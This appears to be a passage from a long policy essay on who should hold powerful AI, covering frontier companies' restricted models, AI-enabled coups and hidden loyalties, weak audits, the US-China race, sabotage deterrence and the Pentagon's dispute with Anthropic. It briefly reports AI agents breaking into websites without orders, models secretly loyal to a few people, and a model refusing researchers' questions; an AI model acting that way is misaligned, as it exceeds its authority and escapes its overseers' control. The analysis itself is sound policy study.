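
### Who gets the strongest tools

OpenAI has also kept some of its best tools from the public. In September 2026 it said that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk on the company's own scale. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber functions. The version on general sale refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

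This is one of the more convincing security arguments that an AI developer has made. Criminals could use the full version to attack hospitals and banks, and OpenAI cannot take it back once they have copied what they need. But the restriction also lets one company decide who may have the best means of attack and defence. OpenAI could let an independent body decide instead. That would probably keep criminals out about as well, and hospitals and foreign governments would depend less on OpenAI's favour.

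Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk said research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The public would then have fewer chances to misuse AI, but the gap between the companies and everyone else would grow.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why that gap matters. People trying to seize a country have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse. AI systems could do their work instead. The report describes three ways this could help a small group. The group's leader might command a large AI workforce that obeys nobody else. Someone might build a secret loyalty into systems that others trust, such as those that run an army. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better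 than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning a coup.

Davidson and his colleagues are as worried about heads of government as about company executives. Their scenarios are forecasts, and nobody has yet taken over a state in this way. But a frontier developer that keeps its best models to itself has at least part of the third advantage, however good its reasons. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, check models for hidden loyalties, and share dangerous capabilities among several parties that can monitor one another.

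Amodei lists AI companies among the actors who might use AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are strong in AI, and other undemocratic countries with large data centres. He admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for him to say. Companies lack a state's legitimacy and machinery, but they could use their products to influence many millions of people. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without oversight, or use their models for propaganda. Being frank about the risk requires little of him, but if companies made such promises, their employees would at least know what to report.

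### Critics of power sought for good reasons

A researcher then at OpenAI made a related criticism of the AI safety movement as a whole. He called it structurally power-seeking, meaning that its members tend to do things that greatly increase their power, such as raising money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and keeping research secret. He did not accuse them of selfishness, and he accepted that nobody gets much done without some power. But he argued that outsiders cannot easily tell whether to trust the members' motives, so they resist, and their resistance can defeat the movement's purpose. He also thought that people who feel they must ensure a good outcome become inclined to control everyone who might spoil their plan, and that pushback makes them more worried and more controlling.

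His remedy was to inform the public, build institutions that keep power from concentrating, and accept that others will make many of the decisions. This is good advice for anyone who has time to persuade people. It does not help much when others are about to make an irreversible mistake, and someone caught in this cycle will usually think they are.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist whose family left Egypt when it was a dictatorship, disagrees with the movement about where the danger lies. In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that many competing AIs would be safer. He compares AI to the printing press, which Pope Alexander VI wanted the Church to control in 1501, rather than to nuclear weapons. In his view, competition among several companies would prevent a monopoly, and models that anyone can download would make one even less likely.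 People could use one company's AI to check another's, and defenders of computer systems would have tools as good as the attackers'.

Naam expects attacks on software to get worse for a while before defenders catch up. The Pope was mostly protecting his own position, but the comparison with the printing press is weakest for the dangers that most worry Naam's opponents, because a press could not help anyone make a plague. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of human extinction, so he and Amodei disagree largely about how serious the threat is. Their disagreement is narrower than it looks, because even the case for careful builders does not require that only one of them lead.

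Another charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the law to suit themselves. Expensive safety tests might ruin a small competitor but barely affect a large one. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which described Amodei's September proposals as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Alberto adds that some people saw Amodei's essay as a marketing ploy before the share sale.

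Lawfare reports that Anthropic defends itself by saying it has tried to exempt smaller companies. Important parts of the California and New York laws it supported apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though start-ups say they still bear the burden. Ojha points out in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. This counts in his favour, although a company in second place can also gain from rules that slow the leader. A rule can be sound even if its sponsor profits from it, so it makes more sense to ask whom the rule would restrain. A power to block dangerous new models would mainly restrain the leading companies, including Anthropic.

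### The five premises at the frontier

The threat premise is fairly strong. Misuse and loss of control are real possibilities, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can already do serious things that nobody asked for. But Amodei's forecast of a captured internet may not come true, and the frontier developers are creating much of the danger, so, like the Athenians, they cannot use all of it to justify having started.

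The best evidence that seeking the lead improves safety is that rivals sometimes copy good behaviour. In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman soon said that OpenAI would do the same. But Amodei admits that Anthropic has also accelerated AI development. Nobody has measured either effect, so an honest observer could believe that Anthropic has made the world safer or more dangerous.

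The weakest premise is that holding the lead is necessary. Amodei says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, a careful developer could stay a little behind, keep much of its influence and push the frontier forward less. It could also campaign for laws that bind everybody, as Anthropic does. Keeping ahead of authoritarian states might still be a reason for American companies as a group to lead, but it does not show which of them should.

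Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out or why he would then stop, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every developer joined it. His answer would help show whether Anthropic seeks the lead only because others would go ahead anyway. A company with only that motive should welcome such a pause, unless it thinks the benefits of AI are worth the danger.

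Proportionality is hard to judge because the people who would bear the risk include billions who have never used these products. A developer may think a small chance of catastrophe is worth taking to cure diseases. But its shareholders gain much more from taking that risk than does a farmer in Bolivia, who had no say in the decision.

On fitness, Amodei comes close to accepting the republican objection. He writes that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and that each needs checks. He has also described the temptation to avoid these checks. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* quotes him calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very difficult to restrain.

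The companies have a mixed record on the tests that separate security from dominance. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on the risks of their own models, and thezvi finds some of the contents embarrassing for them, as one would hope of honest reports. Anthropic has asked for a law that would let the government block its products, and it fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 over limits on the military's use of Claude. But both companies have kept developing more powerful models, and nobody outside them yet has a general veto over what they train.

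### Checks that bind and checks that do not

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customers' data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks and incidents. It can remove narrowly defined passages, but METR can publicly question the removals without revealing the removed text. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological dangers, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

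This access goes well beyond what outsiders usually get at a technology company. But CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that they choose their own reviewers. thezvi thinks the access falls short of the original promise because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen matters a great deal. Factories there picked and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors reported only 7 per cent of factories above the legal limit for one kind of pollution, when the true figure was 59 per cent. The researchers had some auditors assigned at random, paid from a common fund and checked by a second measurement. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they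 visited cut their pollution. METR may be more principled than the Gujarati auditors, but an AI company that dislikes its findings could still invite a different evaluator next year.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies even more on goodwill. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors who receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the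 accord names no common auditor and no single testing method.

The accord may still do some good by giving employees and journalists a standard to cite. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until a legislature codifies them, a company that ignores its auditor risks little more than embarrassment.

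| Check | Who can object | What happens if the company goes ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| METR's access to Anthropic | METR | METR can publish its findings |
| White House accord | An outside auditor and a committee of directors | The accord sets no penalty |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | A fine of up to $1 million for each violation |
| The federal law that Amodei proposed in June | The government, after outside tests | The government can block or reverse a release |

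SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Its fines are small. A million-dollar fine equals about 18 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The company also writes the framework itself, and thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one for the law and kept a separate policy. Only the last check in the table would let an outsider stop a release, and it is still a proposal. Amodei would limit this power to four kinds of danger and add safeguards against political favouritism, because a government could otherwise use the power to punish companies it disliked. Even the proposed law would apply only at release, and a developer might already be using the model privately by then.

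Anthropic has also tried to build a check into its model, Claude. In a constitution published in January 2026, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, the company tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even Anthropic. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The rule addresses the main worry in *AI-Enabled Coups*, that AI workers would obey orders that humans would refuse.

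But Anthropic wrote the rule and trains the model, so it could train another version without it. The constitution says that it does not fully cover some models for specialised uses. Training is also unreliable, and Amodei calls it "more an art than a science". Even if the rule worked perfectly, a model that wrongly judged its developers to be illegitimate might refuse to help them fix a real fault. The rule is worth more if outsiders can find out which models a company runs and who gives them orders. If METR's staff discovered a version of Claude that would obey a handful of executives in anything, they could publish what they found, but they would have no power to switch it off.

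## States that seek AI dominance for national security

A government could order Anthropic to switch such a model off and send in the police if the company refused. But governments also want powerful AI for themselves, and officials in Washington and Beijing say their country's security depends on it.

### The case for a national lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American lead in AI in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to be able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027, and to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, soon afterwards. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could matter as much as the coalition's much better technology did in the 1991 Gulf War, when it destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost few soldiers. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote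 his prediction that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would make the technology safer. If two countries are level, neither can stop to fix a dangerous system without falling behind, but a country two years ahead can spend six months on precautions and still win. AI companies make the same argument for having a careful company in the lead. It shows that a leader has time to be careful, but a government that believes the lead decides everything will be reluctant to give up any of it.

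In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. In a statement at the front, President Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Many of the measures, such as faster permits for data centres, would simply make the country stronger. Others would give it power over people abroad, by getting allies to build on American chips and models and by keeping the best chips from rivals.

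American officials have since described the goal in different ways. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We must stay ahead" that November, and that Trump said "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI.) *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said a few days later that the United States was not trying to strangle China but did insist on a "favorable balance of power" in Asia and the Pacific. A favourable balance could leave China able to defend itself, and unchallenged dominance might not, so a danger that justifies the first does not necessarily justify the second. Chinese planners who hear both descriptions will probably prepare for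 the United States to seek dominance.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI first, keep chips and chip-making machines from its rivals, and use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The coalition would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he adds that democracies should not defend themselves in ways that make them more like their autocratic enemies, and he rules out using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens. A coalition would be harder for one ruler to abuse than a national project, provided the other members could restrain the strongest. But most of the leading developers are American, so the other democracies would depend heavily on American goodwill.

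### Chips and minerals

Export controls are the main way the United States has tried to keep its lead. In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, without a licence. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Hendrickson's warning about confusing survival with security applies to this goal, because it sets no point at which the lead is large enough.

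The controls have probably slowed China. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But Chinese companies have found ways around the rules. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict these rentals too. American rules therefore also bind data centre owners in third countries, who cannot vote in the United States.

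The government still licenses sales to China of one fairly powerful chip, Nvidia's H200. When Trump announced this in December 2025, he said the United States would take a quarter of the revenue, which is an odd condition if the chips endanger the country. Defenders of the sales say Chinese developers who rely on American chips have less reason to build their own. That would be a security reason for the sales, but Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips anyway.

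Even so, refusing to sell a country dangerous technology is a mild way to control it compared with bombing its factories. Export controls best satisfy the necessity premise when they cover only the few chips that matter for weapons or for the most dangerous models. They are harder to justify as necessary when they aim to limit another country's computing power in general, because its hospitals and universities need that power too.

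The Chinese government cites security in much the same way. In its 2017 plan for AI, it observed that developed countries were treating AI as a way to protect national security, and concluded that China had to seize the initiative and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In December 2024 its Ministry of Commerce, citing national security, banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for new American chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China has suspended the ban until late January 2027, but still forbids exports to the American military.

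In a 2021 paper on military AI, Chinese diplomats also urged other countries to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". This is a good principle, and a country in second place has reason to favour it. The security dilemma can operate even if neither government is lying, since each can cite the other's controls as a reason for its own.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. This case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow.

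Seeking dominance through AI creates a danger of war. Superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if it arrived too suddenly for rivals to catch up and could stop even a nuclear power from retaliating. China and Russia would then have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles and hope that the United States would not start a nuclear war in reply.

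Katzke and Futerman think only three things could remove this danger. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide the project, but rivals could detect it by watching the country's electricity use, supply chains and researchers. Or rivals might expect to win, but then the race is too close for anyone to spare time for safety. Espionage adds to the problem, because the United States loses its lead if spies can steal the model, and a rival has more reason to attack if they can't.

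A sudden leap in ability would also make superintelligence harder to control. Safety methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on a far stronger one, and its developers would have little time to invent new ones. If they lost control of a system that could defeat every army, it would endanger them as well as their enemies.

Even an AI that obeyed orders might end democracy in the country that built it. The few people who gave the orders would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over China. A race requires speed and secrecy, so the public would have little say in who those people were. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, but they doubt that the United States would remain democratic if it won the race.

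They also show why a government might race anyway. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which they consider as bad as losing control. A government that believes this will go ahead, even though this risks everybody's life.

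Either of two changes to this example would make holding back safer. The first is inspections that cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20 per cent to 5. The second is a 15 per cent chance that China would start a ruinous war to stop the American project, which would raise the chance of disaster from going ahead to 1 − 0.85 × 0.90, or 23.5 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman therefore think the two countries face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, in which each would rather hold back if the other did. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better if q is more than one in nine, so very little trust would be enough. But if winning alone were worth 9, q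 would have to be more than one half, and if it were worth more than 10, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better however much a state trusts its rival. A president who believes that American superintelligence would be safe and beneficial will probably value winning alone at 9 or more.

The argument depends on AI giving one country a sudden and decisive advantage. If AI improves armies gradually, rivals can keep up and nobody has an urgent reason to attack, which removes much of the trap but also much of the reason to race. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, so their paper is not an argument against all export controls. They also expect that inspectors can tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This seems too hopeful, because the companies that now build the most capable models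 also sell them to ordinary customers, and use similar chips for both.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that the danger of attack could create stability, because no state will try to monopolise superintelligence if every state expects rivals to sabotage such a project. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the project's training runs, then attack power plants or the data centres themselves. They wanted governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also wanted to keep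 the technology from terrorists and to make their own country more competitive.

Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A government can see a missile launch and knows roughly what its own missiles would do in return. But it can't easily see how capable a rival's unfinished model is, and it can't be sure that destroying one data centre will stop the work. Nuclear deterrence also threatens punishment for an attack, whereas mutual sabotage threatens an attack to prevent something from being built.

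A false alarm could therefore start a war. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten large AI projects is a bid for monopoly, and that a rival's intelligence service raises the alarm over 80 per cent of these bids and 20 per cent of harmless projects. Of every hundred projects, it will raise the alarm over 8 bids and 18 harmless projects, so more than two-thirds of its alarms will be false. The problem gets worse as AI does more of the work of building its successors, because a bid for monopoly may look like the next version of a product.

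Defenders of the proposal answer that governments will be tempted to sabotage dangerous projects whether or not anyone approves, so they should agree on what would provoke an attack. This is sensible advice for managing a danger, but a right to sabotage would be close to the general permission for preventive war that Luban opposed, because each state would judge for itself when a rival had gone too far. One attraction of the proposal for a republican is that it tries to stop anyone, including its designers' own country, from gaining a monopoly.

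Wang now runs AI at Meta. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote in a November 2026 essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. If he is right, it will matter much less which country wins.

### Threats to the nation and threats to humanity

In his 2023 doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, the political scientist Nathan Sears asked why great powers so often fail to act together against dangers to everyone. "Macrosecuritization" means presenting something as a threat to a group larger than a nation, in this case humanity. Sears argued that this tends to fail when great powers are rivals, because each comes to see the danger as a matter of its own national security. A central example is the failure of the American and Soviet plans for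 atomic control, when each government cared more about who would have the bomb than about scientists' warnings that it threatened humanity.

Futerman has used this finding to warn campaigners against presenting AI safety to governments as a national security issue. A minister who accepts that AI is powerful enough to kill everyone may conclude that his country must have it first. Sears thought a state that cares about survival would be inconsistent if it ignored a threat to all humanity, since no state can survive without people. In *The Manhattan Trap*, however, Futerman and Katzke reply that a government may think conquest by a rival is more likely than extinction and guard against conquest first.

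Sears studied only a few cases, and the same great powers appear in most of them. Rivalry could also cause both the national framing and the failure, in which case changing the framing would not help. Among the successes, governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, but President Nixon had already given up the American ones, partly because the country had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer states to acquire a cheap substitute. National security concerns therefore helped to produce the treaty, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but these chemicals offered no military advantage, and manufacturers were developing replacements.

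The evidence suggests that governments cooperate despite appeals to national security when they lose little by giving something up. Superintelligence would be a very hard case, because governments would expect to lose a lot by giving it up unless they came to believe that they could not control it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI, as part of their trade talks. China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue but gave no details, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to hold another round by November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both governments' statements, which match closely,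 except that the White House describes the dialogue as being on "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government describes it as being on AI.

The channel could prevent a serious misunderstanding. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had broken into websites without orders, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that China was not under attack if such agents got into Chinese infrastructure. This danger would be greater if both governments expected sabotage. But an investor quoted in the same article says the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

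Chinese commentators asked similar questions. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, set out an agenda for the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in their November AI dialogue?"). It wanted the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly, and what happens if one of them doesn't report.

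After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer version, in which Xi told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The promise also restricts very little, because an officer who spends one second approving each target a machine selects is still involved in the decision.

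The new American chip restrictions had come three days before that meeting. China's commerce ministry said the restrictions broke the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of the mineral ban. The Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News* reported that the two governments had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November. As far as press reports show, neither government had announced any results from the dialogue by early December.

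These talks required very little of either government, so they are weak evidence of motives. Letting the other side's inspectors count the chips in a government's largest data centres would be convincing by the standard Gorbachev set, because a government seeking dominance would hate to do it. Still, the two governments agreed on a telephone line within a few weeks, and a working line is useful even between governments that distrust each other.

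### Power turned inward

A state that builds a powerful tool against foreigners can also use it at home. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, showing who had called whom and when. The public learned of this in 2013, when a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked documents about it. In 2014 an independent government board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled the programme unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it that year.

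The courts and Congress corrected the abuse, but only because somebody broke the rules to reveal it. The secret surveillance court had approved the collection many times. The agency also had too few staff to read more than a tiny part of what it gathered. AI could read nearly all of it and combine it with the location records and other personal data that American agencies can already buy from companies without a warrant.

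Fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, would remove a different limit, the refusal of some soldiers to fire on a crowd. But such weapons might defend a country very well against invasion, which makes it hard to ban them altogether.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the two then disagreed about how its Claude models could be used. Anthropic wanted assurances that they would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from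 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, to drop the limits. In March he declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally keeps for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. This let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters elect the president and Congress writes the laws, so a company that nobody elected should not choose which lawful operations the army may carry out. Lazar made the same complaint when Apple and Google overruled health authorities during the pandemic. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the practical worry that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology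 chief, as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude for weapons development or managing a battlefield, and that a supplier with such terms is a risk to everyone who makes weapons. The terms he describes are much broader than the two limits at the centre of the dispute.

Anthropic can answer that it did not claim any power over the army. A locksmith who won't make a key for the Harts has not taken over their barn, and they can hire another locksmith. The phrase "all lawful purposes" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the law allows a good deal of surveillance that legislators never imagined anyone could carry out on the whole population.

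Hegseth relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts.

| | Federal court in California, August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk, under the law at issue | An adversary | Any person |
| Ruling | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for speaking publicly | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

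In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company and had violated its freedom of speech. In Washington, the majority held that the second law did not require hostile intent, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. It also accepted that no milder measure would be enough. The Pentagon had skipped procedures the law requires before such an order, but the majority called this a harmless error.

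The Washington ruling does not establish that Claude is dangerous. Steptoe explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and interpreted unclear parts of the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved such problems, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivering it.

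The Pentagon was entitled to stop buying Claude. It is harder to see why it also had to stop contractors from using Claude on its projects. Whether that was necessary should depend on the project, since a refusal by Claude might matter in a missile's software but would hardly matter in preparing an invoice. The military also used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to the CNBC reporting that Freedom Bunker cites. It may have had no replacement ready, but using Claude then does not suggest that it thought the model an urgent danger.

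Anthropic's conduct is fairly good evidence that it meant what it said about the two limits, since it says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It is less clear that a company should set them. If Congress banned domestic mass surveillance with AI, officials would have to obey the ban whichever supplier they chose, and citizens would not depend on the scruples of Anthropic's executives.

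On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

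### Security as a reason not to regulate

People who oppose rules on AI often say the rules would let China win. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted works and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". The Action Plan recommended removing regulations that slow AI down and steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

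Some rules could make a country lose its lead, so the claim that a rule would do so should be assessed case by case. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a law makes them test every new model for two weeks. Even if each day of testing shortened the lead by a day, they would keep more than nine-tenths of it after one generation of models. After six generations they would have lost nearly half, unless China also tested its models or the tests prevented accidents that would have caused longer delays. A law as light as California's SB 53 should hardly slow them.

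China also regulates AI. Since 2023 its government has required companies to register public chatbots and submit them for security assessments. Many of these rules exist to control what people can say, so they are a poor model for a democracy. But they show that a country can regulate AI and remain a serious competitor.

Trump has also given a different reason for his caution. In November 2026 he said he was open to reasonable regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. That is a legitimate concern for a president, but an economic one. A useful test for someone who rejects a rule on security grounds is whether they would accept it if China adopted it too. If they would still object, they are probably worried about something else.

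### What a state has that a company lacks

Governments have a duty to protect their citizens that no AI company has to the same degree. American leaders would be negligent to ignore what a hostile power might do with advanced AI, and so would Chinese leaders. The threat premise is therefore fairly strong for both. According to VOA, one analyst says the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. This is a reason to defend against a faster army, but it is weak evidence that China could or would use superintelligence to subdue everyone else.

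It is more doubtful that a lead would keep either country safe. Bessent argues that the most advanced American models are the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese ones. This is plausible, since defenders need to find weaknesses before attackers do. But it is a reason to have very good defensive tools, which a country can have without trying to overpower its rivals. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a serious attempt to win a race to superintelligence could itself cause the attack it was meant to prevent.

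The premise that dominance is necessary is weak for the same reason as in 1946. Neither government has offered the other terms that would be safe to accept and damaging to refuse, so neither can say that agreement is impossible. States can take some milder measures without an agreement, such as protecting power grids, guarding models against theft and controlling a short list of chips.

When judging whether seeking AI dominance is proportionate, each government counts mainly the effects on its own people, as realists say it should. But a superintelligence that escaped human control or a war between nuclear powers would kill people in countries that had no part in the decision. A farmer in Bolivia, for example, has no more say over the American or Chinese government than over an AI company.

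States differ from companies most in their fitness to hold power. American voters can remove their leaders, and they defeated the president's party in the November 2026 midterms. The Pentagon has to obey the courts, which ruled against it in one case and for it in another. Chinese citizens have no comparable way to remove Xi, whom most observers expect to win a fourth term in 2027, and Chinese courts answer to the party he leads. This is a good reason to trust an American lead more than a Chinese one, as long as American institutions can check the people who control the technology.

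But a state also has soldiers, prisons and spies, and a government that misuses AI may command the police that a company would have to fear. Elections also protect only those who can vote in them, and the people of Mytilene, for example, could not vote in Athens.
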